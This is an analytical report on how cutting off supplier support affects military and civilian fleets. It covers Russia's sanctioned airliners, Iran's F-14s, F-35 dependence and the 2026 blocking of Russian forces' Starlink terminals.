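Aircraft need more parts, inspections and expert help than almost any factory machine, so they are a good test of withdrawing support, the method that a proposed American ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China would use. Russian airlines have flown Western jets without the makers' help since 2022, and Iran has kept American F-14 fighters in service without it since 1979. There is no sign that anyone sent a shutdown command to either fleet. Foreign buyers of the F-35, a newer American fighter, still have full support, but in 2025 some began to ask what would happen if it stopped.

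### How Russia kept the leased jets

In February 2022 Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, 70% of them were foreign-made, and those planes carried 95% of the country's air traffic. The leased aircraft were worth more than $10 billion.

Estimates of the number of foreign-owned planes vary. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said that lessors, the companies that rent out aircraft, had demanded 515 back, according to a Kennan Institute blog. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) puts the number leased from abroad at 700. Savelyev also said that Russia had lost 78 planes to seizures at foreign airports, according to Aviación al Día's *Russia says 78 of its aircraft have been seized abroad* (2022). If all 78 were among the 515, about 437 stayed in Russia.

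The fullest account of how Russia kept the leased aircraft comes from a London insurance case, the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The case deals with 147 of the aircraft and 16 separate engines, together insured for more than $4.5 billion. In January 2022 the head of AerCap, the largest claimant, warned the Irish foreign minister that if sanctions came, "Russia would never give the aircraft back and won't pay".

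The EU announced its sanctions late on 25 February. The High Court found that Russia's transport ministry met the airlines the next morning and told the state-owned Aeroflot group not to hand over any planes. The ministry left private airlines to deal with their lessors, but made clear that they would be wise to wait. Over the following week the civil aviation agency, Rosaviatsia, told airlines to keep flying even if their planes' airworthiness certificates were suspended. Some of its regional offices proposed moving the planes to the Russian register. On 5 March the agency in effect told airlines to stop flying leased planes abroad, and phoned their chief executives to make sure they had received the message.

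Between 6 and 9 March, a few airlines with Turkish links disobeyed and returned 22 planes to their owners, in several cases by deception. One of them, Azur Air, flew a jet to Egypt and immobilised it there.

A ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March. At first it exempted planes on international flights, and some insurers argued that an airline could have used the exemption to fly a jet out and leave it with its owner, an interpretation the judge thought absurd. In May the government ended the exemption for planes being returned to lessors in "unfriendly" states. It later extended the ban to the end of 2025.

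Also in March 2022, Vladimir Putin signed a law that let airlines put leased jets on the Russian register. The Russian aviation expert Vadim Lukashevich, quoted in DW's *Sanctions*, said this "effectively meant we have stolen the planes". Airlines hesitated at first because they feared losing their foreign partners, but most evidently went on to re-register jets. A list published by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2025), gives both old and new registrations. One Azur Air Boeing 757, for example, has gone from the Bermudan VQ-BEY to the Russian RA-73072.

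The High Court ruled that the lessors lost their planes on 10 March and that the export ban caused the loss, so the insurers who covered war risks had to pay. The Legal 500 puts the award at £809 million, the largest ever made by a UK court. In September 2025 the judge refused the insurers permission to appeal and added about $240 million in interest, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian aircraft policy claims*. Western insurers therefore bore much of the cost of the seizure, while Russian airlines kept using the planes. Most of the 147 planes were still carrying passengers in Russia, according to a 2025 note on the ruling by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

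### What the suppliers withheld

The United States and the EU banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing ended their technical support, which normally includes revised manuals, software updates and engineers' advice on damage the manuals do not cover. Russian airlines also lost access to the makers' maintenance centres abroad. The Odessa Journal describes two heavy inspections this put at risk, a C check every 18 months to two years and a much deeper D check every six to 12 years.

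Those intervals help explain why the fleet did not quickly stop flying. A jet that had its D check in January 2022 would next be due for one between 2028 and 2034.

The American rules also apply in third countries. Vinson & Elkins' *Key Questions About Aircraft in Russia*, a law firm's guide, explains that the rules cover re-exports as well as direct sales, and that in March 2022 the Commerce Department began naming aircraft it considered in violation. A company that refuels or repairs a named plane risks American penalties, even outside the United States. The list works much like the blocklist of stolen phones, except that airports and repair shops refuse service instead of mobile networks. Re-registration also made the planes harder to fly abroad. The Carnegie Endowment notes that regulators treat a plane on two registers as a safety risk, and that even China and Turkey refused to admit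 such planes.

Russian airlines found parts in several ways, including stripping stored aircraft. They had reportedly begun doing this by July 2022, and Rosaviatsia formally allowed it at the end of that year, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*. Espreso's *Russia's civil aircraft fleet could halve by 2026* (2025) reports that Aeroflot agreed to take eight Boeings from a cargo airline solely to dismantle them, for about $130 million, or roughly $16 million per plane.

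Complete aircraft also still reach Russia. In May 2026 The Insider traced a used Airbus A320 that had passed through Turkey and Oman and changed registration before arriving there. Russian airlines have gone back to older aircraft as well. RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* reports plans to return 12 mothballed planes to service in 2026, including a type that Russia had grounded over safety concerns.

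### How many still fly

No single count covers all the years since the invasion. *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (Philip, 2023) cites the data company Cirium, which found 467 Airbus and Boeing jets in operation in March 2023, down from 544 a year earlier. The difference of 77 equals the number of jets that the Carnegie Endowment says lessors impounded abroad. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a shortage of parts had grounded few planes in the first year.

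Later official figures include Russian-made planes. The head of Rosaviatsia, Dmitry Yadrov, said that airlines had to retire 58 aircraft in 2024 because of accidents or faults they could not repair, which left them with 1,138 planes. By December 2025 the fleet was 1,135, of which 1,088 were in operation, which left only 4% idle, according to figures in The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025).

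The Russian business daily Kommersant found many more idle planes. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) summarises its June 2026 count, in which 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines, or 19.3%, were not flying. The official count may treat a plane waiting for an engine as in operation. Experts consider about 10% normal, or 67 planes, so after four years of sanctions these airlines had roughly 63 more idle planes than normal. This excludes any planes they had already scrapped or stripped.

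The idle planes are concentrated in a few airlines. The Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 aircraft out of service, which is about the normal rate. The other large airlines together had 93 of 322 out of service, and S7, the largest private carrier, had 33 of 104. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that airlines with more of the newer Western jets have had the most trouble getting engines, parts and maintenance.

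The A320neo, a recent Airbus model, is the worst affected. Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 A320neo-family jets by January 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025). The grounded jets have Pratt & Whitney engines, some of which contain a metal defect that requires early removal and inspection. Airlines in other countries have also had to ground planes because of the defect, but they can send their engines to the maker, which sanctions prevent Russian airlines from doing.

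Some predictions of collapse have been badly wrong. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said the Russian fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, but Kommersant found nothing close to that. Oliver Wyman's much milder 2023 forecast was that the fleet would be 25% smaller in 2033 than in January 2022. Rosaviatsia's worst case, also from October 2025, was the loss of 339 aircraft over five years, including 109 foreign-made planes. Passengers have hardly noticed so far, at least at the national carrier. Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions in June* (2026) puts the group's traffic at 26 million people in the first half of 2026, up 0.3% on the year before.

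In October 2026, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Moscow had proposed a wet lease, in which the owner supplies the crew and maintenance along with the aircraft. The planes would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese airlines would risk sanctions. Russia's own alternative, the MC-21, was designed around Western engines and other parts that its maker then had to replace. *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) quotes an engineer who worked on the plane's testing as saying that production "will be limited".

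### Safety and cost

Russia's aviation safety record is better than one would expect from its maintenance record. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that 2022 and 2023 were safer than 2021, when Russia had 31 crashes, including military and private aircraft. In August 2026, industry insiders told Roslyakov that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis, though they expected the fleet to keep shrinking.

The main evidence on the other side is a count by Aviaincident, a channel that monitors Russian aviation. It recorded about four times as many incidents in 2025 as in the same period of 2024, when there were just over 200. An incident can be much less serious than a crash. A fourfold rise in one year is surprisingly sharp for a fleet that is wearing out gradually, so some of it may reflect better reporting. The rise should still be taken seriously, because airlines that do their own heavy repairs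 with second-hand parts have less margin for error, and some of the resulting damage may take years to show.

Cost is harder to measure. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claims that buying parts through intermediaries has raised maintenance costs by 38%, according to The Odessa Journal's *A collapse is expected in Russia's passenger air transportation market*. The agency belongs to one side in the war, and its forecast that the fleet would halve was much too pessimistic, so the figure deserves some caution.

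The planes have also lost much of their value to their owners. A lessor needs unbroken maintenance records to rent a jet to another airline. Fortune (2022) quoted the consultant Quentin Brasie as saying, "Unless you have those records, the aircraft is virtually worthless." Rosaviatsia seems to have understood this, because on 4 March 2022 it ordered special measures to preserve the records of leased aircraft. However, records kept in Russia since then may not convince a foreign regulator.

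### Iran's F-14s

Iran lost its supplier much earlier. In 1974 the shah ordered 80 F-14s, with spare parts and 284 long-range Phoenix missiles, for $2 billion, according to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. Seventy-nine had arrived before the 1979 Islamic Revolution, and the US Navy took the last one. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, adds that the sale included ten years of spare parts and training for Iranian pilots. The United States had therefore already supplied much of what it later tried to withhold.

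The new government did not want the fighters at first and discussed selling them back. Then students seized the American embassy in November 1979, and President Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. When Iraq invaded the following September, Iran needed its best fighter. The American technicians had left, but Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, a think tank, says the Iranians quickly made the planes fully operational. They also brought back American-trained pilots who had been purged in the revolution to teach others.

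Nadimi estimates that Iran kept 20 to 30 F-14s operational during the eight-year war, or 25% to 38% of those delivered. Many of the others became "hangar queens", grounded and stripped for parts. Combat explains only a little of the gap, since The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* counts eight losses in the whole war. The planes that flew were effective. By some estimates, they shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft, although such tallies tend to be too high.

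Iran's stocks ran down quickly. It fired almost all of its Phoenix missiles, and its engineers adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, to be fired from aircraft. They also began to copy key components of the F-14, and this work later helped Iran develop missiles and drones.

Smugglers supplied other parts. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into F-14 parts stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* notes that the US government itself sold Iran F-14 parts in the Iran-Contra affair, the secret arms deals of the mid-1980s, and that dealers later bought surplus parts from the government and resold them to Iran. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, 27 years into the embargo, the Pentagon had them torn apart to keep their components out of Iranian hands.

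Tom Cooper, an Austrian military aviation analyst, believes that about 10 of Iran's original 79 F-14s were operational when the latest conflict with Israel and the United States began in 2026. *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Israel bombed two at Tehran's Mehrabad airport that could no longer fly but were still useful for parts. Israel said in March 2026 that it had destroyed several more, but Cooper is sceptical because he recognised some of the targets in the Israeli footage as wooden decoys. A few real F-14s may therefore survive.

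The F-14s would not be much use in a modern air battle. Ward Carroll, a retired US Navy officer who flew in them, says that against an F-18 or F-35 "a Tomcat would have no chance". The embargo is only part of the reason, since the design dates from around 1970 and the US Navy retired its own F-14s two decades ago.

### What an F-35 needs from the United States

The F-35 depends on its supplier day to day. Before a mission, ground crews load it with mission data files, which describe enemy air defences, among other things. The aircraft uses them to identify radars and to plot the route on which it is least likely to be seen. According to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis from March 2025, most foreign users rely on facilities in the United States to program and test these files. They pay all the costs of the unit that does this work for them, but American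 policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. In 2009, the United States definitively refused Britain's request for its own reprogramming laboratory.

The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which also manages maintenance and orders parts. The United States is replacing ALIS with a newer network called ODIN. Many of the electronic boxes are sealed, so users have to send them to designated facilities for repair. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. TWZ considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to smuggle parts for such a plane. Even the US military has trouble keeping its F-35s available, often because it lacks spare parts.

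A user that lost this support could fly for a while on the parts it had in stock. Its last mission data files would still load, but they would go out of date as the enemy moved its air defences or changed its radars.

Unlike other F-35 operators, Israel negotiated the right to operate outside the network, install its own software and carry out heavy maintenance itself, although it still needs parts from abroad. Turkey is the only country expelled from the programme, in 2019, after it bought Russian air defence missiles. It had paid for some jets but never received them, and it has since flown a prototype of its own stealth fighter. Nobody has yet cut off an F-35 fleet in service, so predictions of how quickly one would decline are informed guesses.

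### The kill-switch scare

Rumours of a hidden off switch in the F-35 spread in March 2025, after the United States abruptly halted military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Belgium's defence chief said his country had "no indication" that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in self-defence. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme then said, "There is no kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) read the denial as a sign of real concern abroad. Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, reproduced the statement on its website in *There Is No Kill Switch*.

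These denials are probably true. TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch, and building one into a jet that the United States and its allies also fly would be dangerous, since an enemy might find it. But the buyers were worried more broadly about whether the United States would remain a reliable ally. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* points out that neither Canada's prime minister, who was reviewing his country's order, nor Portugal's defence minister, who had voiced similar doubts, had mentioned a kill switch. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish member of parliament quoted by National Security Journal, thought that withholding spare parts would be enough to disable the jets, and concluded that "buying American weapons is a security risk that we can not run".

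The United States has reasons not to cut off a buyer. Doing so would alarm the others, and foreign sales help spread the cost of the F-35 programme, which Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) puts at more than $1.7 trillion over its lifetime. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI accepted that the dependence is real but thought the worry about it misplaced. He argued that a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would have bigger problems than its mission data. He thought building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment.

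The term "kill switch" came up again in 2026 in a dispute over AI. On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, which responded by suspending the models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, but the French MEP Christophe Grudler said the episode showed that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". On 16 July the State Department sent its diplomats a cable with arguments against this view, including that "there is no government 'magic button'", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The department also told them to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures that restrict American technology firms.

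The cable does not mention fighters. Users of an AI model that runs on its maker's computers lose it the moment the maker withdraws it, whereas the buyer of an F-35 has the jet in its own hangar, with some spares and the latest data already on hand. If anything, the June ban gave the critics a better example than the aircraft had, because the cut-off happened and affected allies.

### How fast the fleets decline

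Russia's airliner fleet has declined slowly. More than four years after the cut-off, about 81% of the planes at the largest airlines were flying, compared with about 90% normally. Iran's F-14 fleet shrank much faster, to well under half its original size within its first decade without support, and then took almost 40 years to drop to about 10 planes.

The supply of parts probably explains much of the difference. Thousands of similar Airbuses and Boeings fly around the world, and a broker in a third country can buy one without attracting much notice. Only the United States and Iran ever flew the F-14, so Iran had to steal parts, buy them from American surplus or make them itself. About 20 countries have joined the F-35 programme, but its components are tightly controlled, so an F-35 fleet cut off from its suppliers would be more like the F-14 than the A320, and would probably decline faster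 than either.

Age also affects how well equipment holds up without support. TWZ's editor, Tyler Rogoway, argues that more advanced weapons degrade faster without it. Russia's experience with airliners fits his argument. About half of its A320neos were grounded within three years while the rest of the fleet did far better, though the engine defect exaggerates the contrast.

Counts of flying aircraft can also mislead. An airliner has to fly safely several times a day for years, and the aviation authorities that would normally certify its safety no longer do so for Russia's airliners. A fighter can be airworthy but unfit for combat. An F-14 without Phoenix missiles lacked the weapon it was designed around, and an F-35 with old mission data might take off normally but fly within range of a radar its systems could not identify.

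Withdrawing support from a fleet with full stores may gain the controller little in a war that lasts a few weeks, unless the aircraft need fresh data to survive. It can do real damage over a longer war, although Iran fought Iraq for eight years with fighters whose makers had stopped supporting them before the war began.

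## Blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals in 2026

In early February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using in Ukraine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Russia had thousands of them. The terminals became useless almost at once, whereas Russia's airliners and Iran's fighters had kept flying for years on stored, stripped or smuggled parts.

A Starlink terminal is a small, flat antenna that connects its user to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. Each terminal has its own identifiers and belongs to a customer account. SpaceX can also see where each terminal is, according to the Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak in Kitachayev's *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026). The company can therefore deny service to a single terminal, every terminal in an area, or any terminal that moves too fast.

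### Two armies on one network

The main barrier to Russian use of Starlink before 2026 seems to have been a geofence around Russia. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that terminals did not work inside Russia but began working as they approached the Ukrainian border.

Moving the geofence to the front line would not have separated Ukrainian users from Russian ones, because the two armies' positions overlap in a wide grey zone and the line keeps shifting. A boundary on the Ukrainian side of that zone would have cut off Ukrainian soldiers, and one on the Russian side would have left the Russian units farthest forward connected. Geofences also restrict both sides. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, points out that SpaceX's limits on service over Russian territory kept Russians from using it there but also hampered Ukrainian strikes.

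Russian drones made the problem worse because they fly over places such as Kyiv, where Ukrainian soldiers, companies and emergency services most need a connection. Blocking terminals there by location would disconnect those users too.

A blocklist would also have been difficult, because SpaceX or Ukraine would have had to identify the Russian terminals. Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by the autumn of 2025, but only half had come through official channels, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). The rest had presumably come through volunteers, private buyers and resellers. In SpaceX's records, a terminal that a Russian middleman had bought abroad could look much like one that a Polish volunteer had bought for a Ukrainian unit.

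An allowlist avoids this problem because Ukraine has to identify only its own terminals. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, called an allowlist the only technical solution, according to the ministry's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*.

### From trenches to drones

Russian troops turned to Starlink because their own equipment was poor. Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that Russia has spent hundreds of billions of roubles on Sozvezdie-M2, a digital command system that still does not fully work. An older satellite network, Gonets, can carry only short text messages.

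SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia. According to the military analyst Mick Ryan, reports emerged in 2023 and 2024 that Russian forces were acquiring it on the black market, from third-party suppliers and by capturing Ukrainian equipment. The Insider's *No connection* describes how buyers activated accounts in the names of front people in other countries. Some smuggled terminals appeared in Russian government databases as complying with technical regulations. Soldiers tried to get the terminals as close to the front as possible and mounted some transmitters on horses as mobile access points.

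Russian forces at first used the terminals mainly to talk to one another and to send drone video back to headquarters. In November 2025, Russian units began fitting them to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, according to *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that maps the war daily. A Molniya normally flies about 30 km. A satellite link let its operator steer it much further and made it hard to jam. In January, Russian drones hit vehicles on a major supply road up to 100 km behind the front.

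In mid-January, Russian forces fitted Starlink to a larger drone, the BM-35, which gave it a reported range of up to 500 km. BM-35s reached Kyiv on 26 January. The next day, drones struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. The Insider calls this attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian use of Starlink, but those drones may not have used Starlink. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advised Fedorov, thought they had more likely used a mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another.

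### Why the block took years

SpaceX and Ukraine took only ten days to get from the drones over Kyiv to the mass disconnection of 5 February, so missing technology probably did not cause the long delay beforehand.

One reason to delay blocking the terminals was the risk to Ukraine's own army. Starlink was its main means of communication, many of its terminals had no official record, and any unit that failed to register would lose its connection, even during battle. While Russians used Starlink mostly in trenches and command posts, tolerating it may have seemed less harmful than blocking it. Blocking became worth the risk once Russia had Starlink-equipped drones that could hunt moving vehicles far behind the front and fly over Kyiv.

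Ukraine could not make the decision alone. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access*, SpaceX went years without blocking Russian use outright, and Musk repeatedly made the decisive call on access. In late January, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly urged Musk to stop the Russians from using the service, and after the cut-off Sikorski wrote, "Better late than never."

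### Registration and cut-off

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, and by 31 January it was cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than a threshold reported to be between 70 and 90 km/h. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* cites an estimate that the limit was just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. Musk soon said that the measures seemed to have worked. But the limit did not affect terminals in trenches or on slow ground robots, and Russian troops still had thousands of those connections.

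On 2 February, Fedorov announced that the government had approved an allowlist and that SpaceX would disconnect every terminal not on it. The registration process depended on who owned the terminal:

- Soldiers submitted its number through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, usually through their unit's communications officer. They did not have to hand over the terminal or its account details.
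- Civilians had to visit a government service centre with an identity document and a taxpayer number. Anyone with more than one terminal had to bring all of them.
- Businesses were to apply through Diia, the state's online services portal.

The ministry refused to let civilians register online, citing security. Requiring them to register in person is inconvenient, but it makes it harder for someone in Russia to register terminals under stolen Ukrainian identities.

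According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification*, the first list contained terminals submitted by 23:59 on 3 February. This gave users less than two days after Fedorov's announcement to submit theirs. Russian terminals began failing in large numbers on the evening of 4 February, and the next day Fedorov said that SpaceX had blocked them.

Some Ukrainians lost their connections too. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that SpaceX had cut off unregistered military terminals in some places. Registration could take 48 hours because the ministry and SpaceX updated the list only once a day, and users could not check whether they were on it. Russian strikes had knocked out the power at many service centres, where queues formed early in the morning. Registration was even harder for businesses, because the ministry had promised to open their online application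 on 3 February but was still telling users after the cut-off that the service was coming soon.

The cut-off seems to have done modest damage to Ukraine's army. Beskrestnov said it caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, and *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW (Centre for Eastern Studies), reports that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time. Mistakes were also reversible, because a blocked terminal could work again once its owner registered it. That would not have been possible with an embedded lock that damaged the device.

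### What the Russians lost

Ukrainian officials made the largest claims. On 5 February Beskrestnov wrote that Russian command and control had "completely collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. The Ukrainian government's Stratcom Centre, which handles its wartime messaging, called the Russian position close to critical. The partisan group Atesh claimed that 12 Russian soldiers had died when their own side fired on them after losing contact, but The War Zone could not verify this.

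The official numbers are weaker evidence that the disconnection reduced fighting than they first appear. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and at most 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. However, The Insider notes that the daily average for January and February was about 180, so 1 February was unusually violent. The count had also fallen by 2 February, two days before the mass disconnection.

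Complaints from the Russian side are more convincing, because pro-war bloggers did not want to make Ukraine look good. Alexander Sladkov, a war correspondent, wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Others reported command posts without video and soldiers asking the public for money to buy radio equipment. One video showed soldiers using a disabled terminal as a lunch table. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, denied that the shutdown had affected drone units, and the army's head of communications claimed that only some units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. The bloggers dismissed these statements as stale public relations.

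Most outside analysts agreed that the disruption was real, but they disagreed about its severity. OSW judged that Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, and some sources said this had limited their activity. In RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026), the head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russian coordination had slowed considerably and attacks had become less intense. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), an independent group of Russian investigators, found no panic and no significant loss of command and control, only a possible delay in reactions. Its data suggested that the Russian army had not been caught by surprise.

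These accounts may differ partly because they describe different levels of the army. A headquarters in the rear can use a cable or a fixed satellite dish, but an assault group or a drone crew near the front has few substitutes for Starlink. Ilya Abishev, a military analyst at the BBC's Russian service, told Kitachayev that front-line units suffered most.

The clearest loss was in drone strikes far behind the front. Rubikon, Russia's best-known drone unit, had been publishing videos of such strikes with their locations. The Institute for the Study of War found that after 4 February the unit kept posting videos but stopped giving detailed locations. The Insider found no video from the unit since the start of February showing a strike deep in the Ukrainian rear. Rubikon might have hidden locations for other reasons, but Ukrainian soldiers also reported that Molniya drones had disappeared from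 supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

Russia could still hit targets at long range by other means. On 1 February, as the first restrictions took effect, drones struck a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people. Beskrestnov said the drones were Shaheds, which are larger, Iranian-designed attack drones, and were using a mesh network. Later that month, a Ukrainian military spokesman said Russian forces in the Zaporizhzhia region were launching fewer small drones but more glide bombs.

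### How much ground it was worth

Ukraine attacked east of Zaporizhzhia from 8 February, though its officials did not comment on any gains. BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) carried an AFP analysis of the Institute for the Study of War's data, which found that Ukraine retook 201 square km between 11 and 15 February, the most in so short a period since its June 2023 counter-offensive.

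Russia had controlled only 72 of the 201 square km, and its army had merely claimed to hold the other 129. The Insider's estimate of the Ukrainian advance in the same part of the front is more conservative, at 49 square km. Some of the reported gains may also have been old. Gwara Media quoted a soldier who laughed at reports that Ukraine had just liberated villages that he said it had held for two months.

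The Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine was probably exploiting Russia's loss of Starlink in its counterattacks, but it also mentioned restrictions on Telegram, the messaging app through which many Russian units shared coordinates and video. Russia's internet censor had begun slowing the app on 10 February. Ukraine had also moved troops to the area. According to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Feb. 16-20, 2026* (2026), most of the progress came in the first week. This would fit a temporary shock to Russian communications, although many offensives slow after a week anyway.

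The longer slowdown in Russia's advance is even harder to attribute to the Starlink block. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026) reports that Russia gained an average of 2.9 square km a day in the first four months of 2026, 70% less than the 9.8 a year earlier, and lost a net 116 square km in April. The Institute for the Study of War lists the block among several possible causes and warns that the muddy season and Russia's new infiltration tactics complicate the comparison. Much of the slowdown also came before the block. Russia took around 600 square km in November 2025, but just over 200 in December by AFP's count.

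By 1 November, the institute judged that Russia had lost the initiative in the theatre as a whole, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*. Ukraine's drones had been hitting supply routes deep behind Russian lines since the spring, and Kuragina attributes much of their success to SpaceX's satellites. The allowlist probably contributed to Russia's loss of initiative by leaving only Ukraine with the better network. But nobody can separate its effect from those of Ukraine's new weapons and troop movements and Russia's losses, so it would be wrong to credit the allowlist with most of the result.

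### Attempts to get back online

To get their blocked terminals working again, Russians needed a Ukrainian to register them. Recruiters offered money to residents of Ukraine to register terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said that people in Russia were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing the same. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations.

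A Ukrainian hacker group, the 256 Cyber Assault Division, exploited the demand by setting up fake registration services on Telegram. Customers gave the group the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and paid it almost $6,000. The group also identified 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russian forces. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. If the claim of 200 registrations is true, that is only 8% of the number of terminals this operation alone exposed.

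Even a registered terminal might not have kept working for long. Stupak pointed out that SpaceX would still see it on the Russian side of the front. Location data can therefore help to catch registered terminals in the wrong place, at least outside the grey zone. Ruslan Leviev, who founded the Conflict Intelligence Team, suggested that soldiers might instead alter a terminal's serial number. To get past an allowlist, they would need to copy the number of a registered terminal, and SpaceX could presumably notice the same number in two places.

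### Radios, cables and Russian satellites

Other units replaced Starlink with fibre-optic cable, field telephone lines, cheap Chinese radios, and chains of Wi-Fi antennas that relayed data forward from a connection in the rear. Ukrainian drone crews hunted the antennas and the people putting them up. By 9 February, according to OSW, Russia had also begun sending the front large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites.

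These satellites are geostationary, which means they stay above the same point on the equator at an altitude of about 36,000 km. A drone's video has to travel up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's command has to make the same trip back. At the speed of light, the four legs take almost half a second:

4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.48 s

In that time, a BM-35 flying at 150 km/h covers 20 metres, enough to miss a moving lorry. With a satellite 500 km up, the delay is under a hundredth of a second, and the drone moves less than a third of a metre. Real systems add further delays, but the difference in altitude alone explains why a geostationary link that can carry messages is poorly suited to steering a drone at a moving target.

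Soldiers also had more ordinary complaints about Yamal. The Insider quotes a review from a pro-war channel, which said that wind or snow shifted the large dish and broke the connection, that 50 gigabytes cost 6,000 roubles (about $75), and that soldiers needed an internet connection to find the code for setting up the dish. The dishes also helped Ukrainian forces find company and battalion command posts. RazomUA's *30cm antenna instead of 90* reports that Russia has since sent the front large numbers of a compact terminal, the Spirit-030, with an antenna a third the size of the earlier one. The smaller antenna is easier to hide but does not reduce the delay.

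The closest Russian equivalent to Starlink is Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites built by the company Bureau 1440. Russia launched the first 16 in March 2026, the month after the cut-off, and another 16 in July. Euromaidan Press' *After SpaceX cuts off Starlink access, Russia launches first 16 satellites* estimates that stable service needs 200 to 250. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2026) reports that 30 were still in orbit on 3 November. That is 12% to 15% of the number needed. Russia has since launched a third batch, as Vivdych (2026) reported on 4 December in *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*.

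Even a small satellite constellation has some military value. In April, Militarnyi's *Study* found that three earlier prototypes gave connections of 15 to 20 minutes as they passed over Ukraine. By November, a security expert cited by the same outlet thought Russia had at least two good connection windows a day, each lasting more than an hour. A commander could plan a drone strike for one window, but troops attacked between windows could not wait for the next.

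Ukrainian military intelligence said in early November that Russia was already using Rassvet over Ukraine to guide drones. In December, it reported finding satellite equipment inside a Molniya, a type of drone that had carried Starlink a year earlier. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* cautions that the scale of this use remains unclear. Although both claims come from Ukraine, which has an interest in persuading its allies to restrict the parts Rassvet needs, the recovered drone is better evidence than a forecast.

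### Was Starlink replaceable?

Two weeks after the cut-off, Kolomychenko argued that the Russian army could operate without Starlink because it still had radios, cables and specialised military equipment. The loss would mean "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems".

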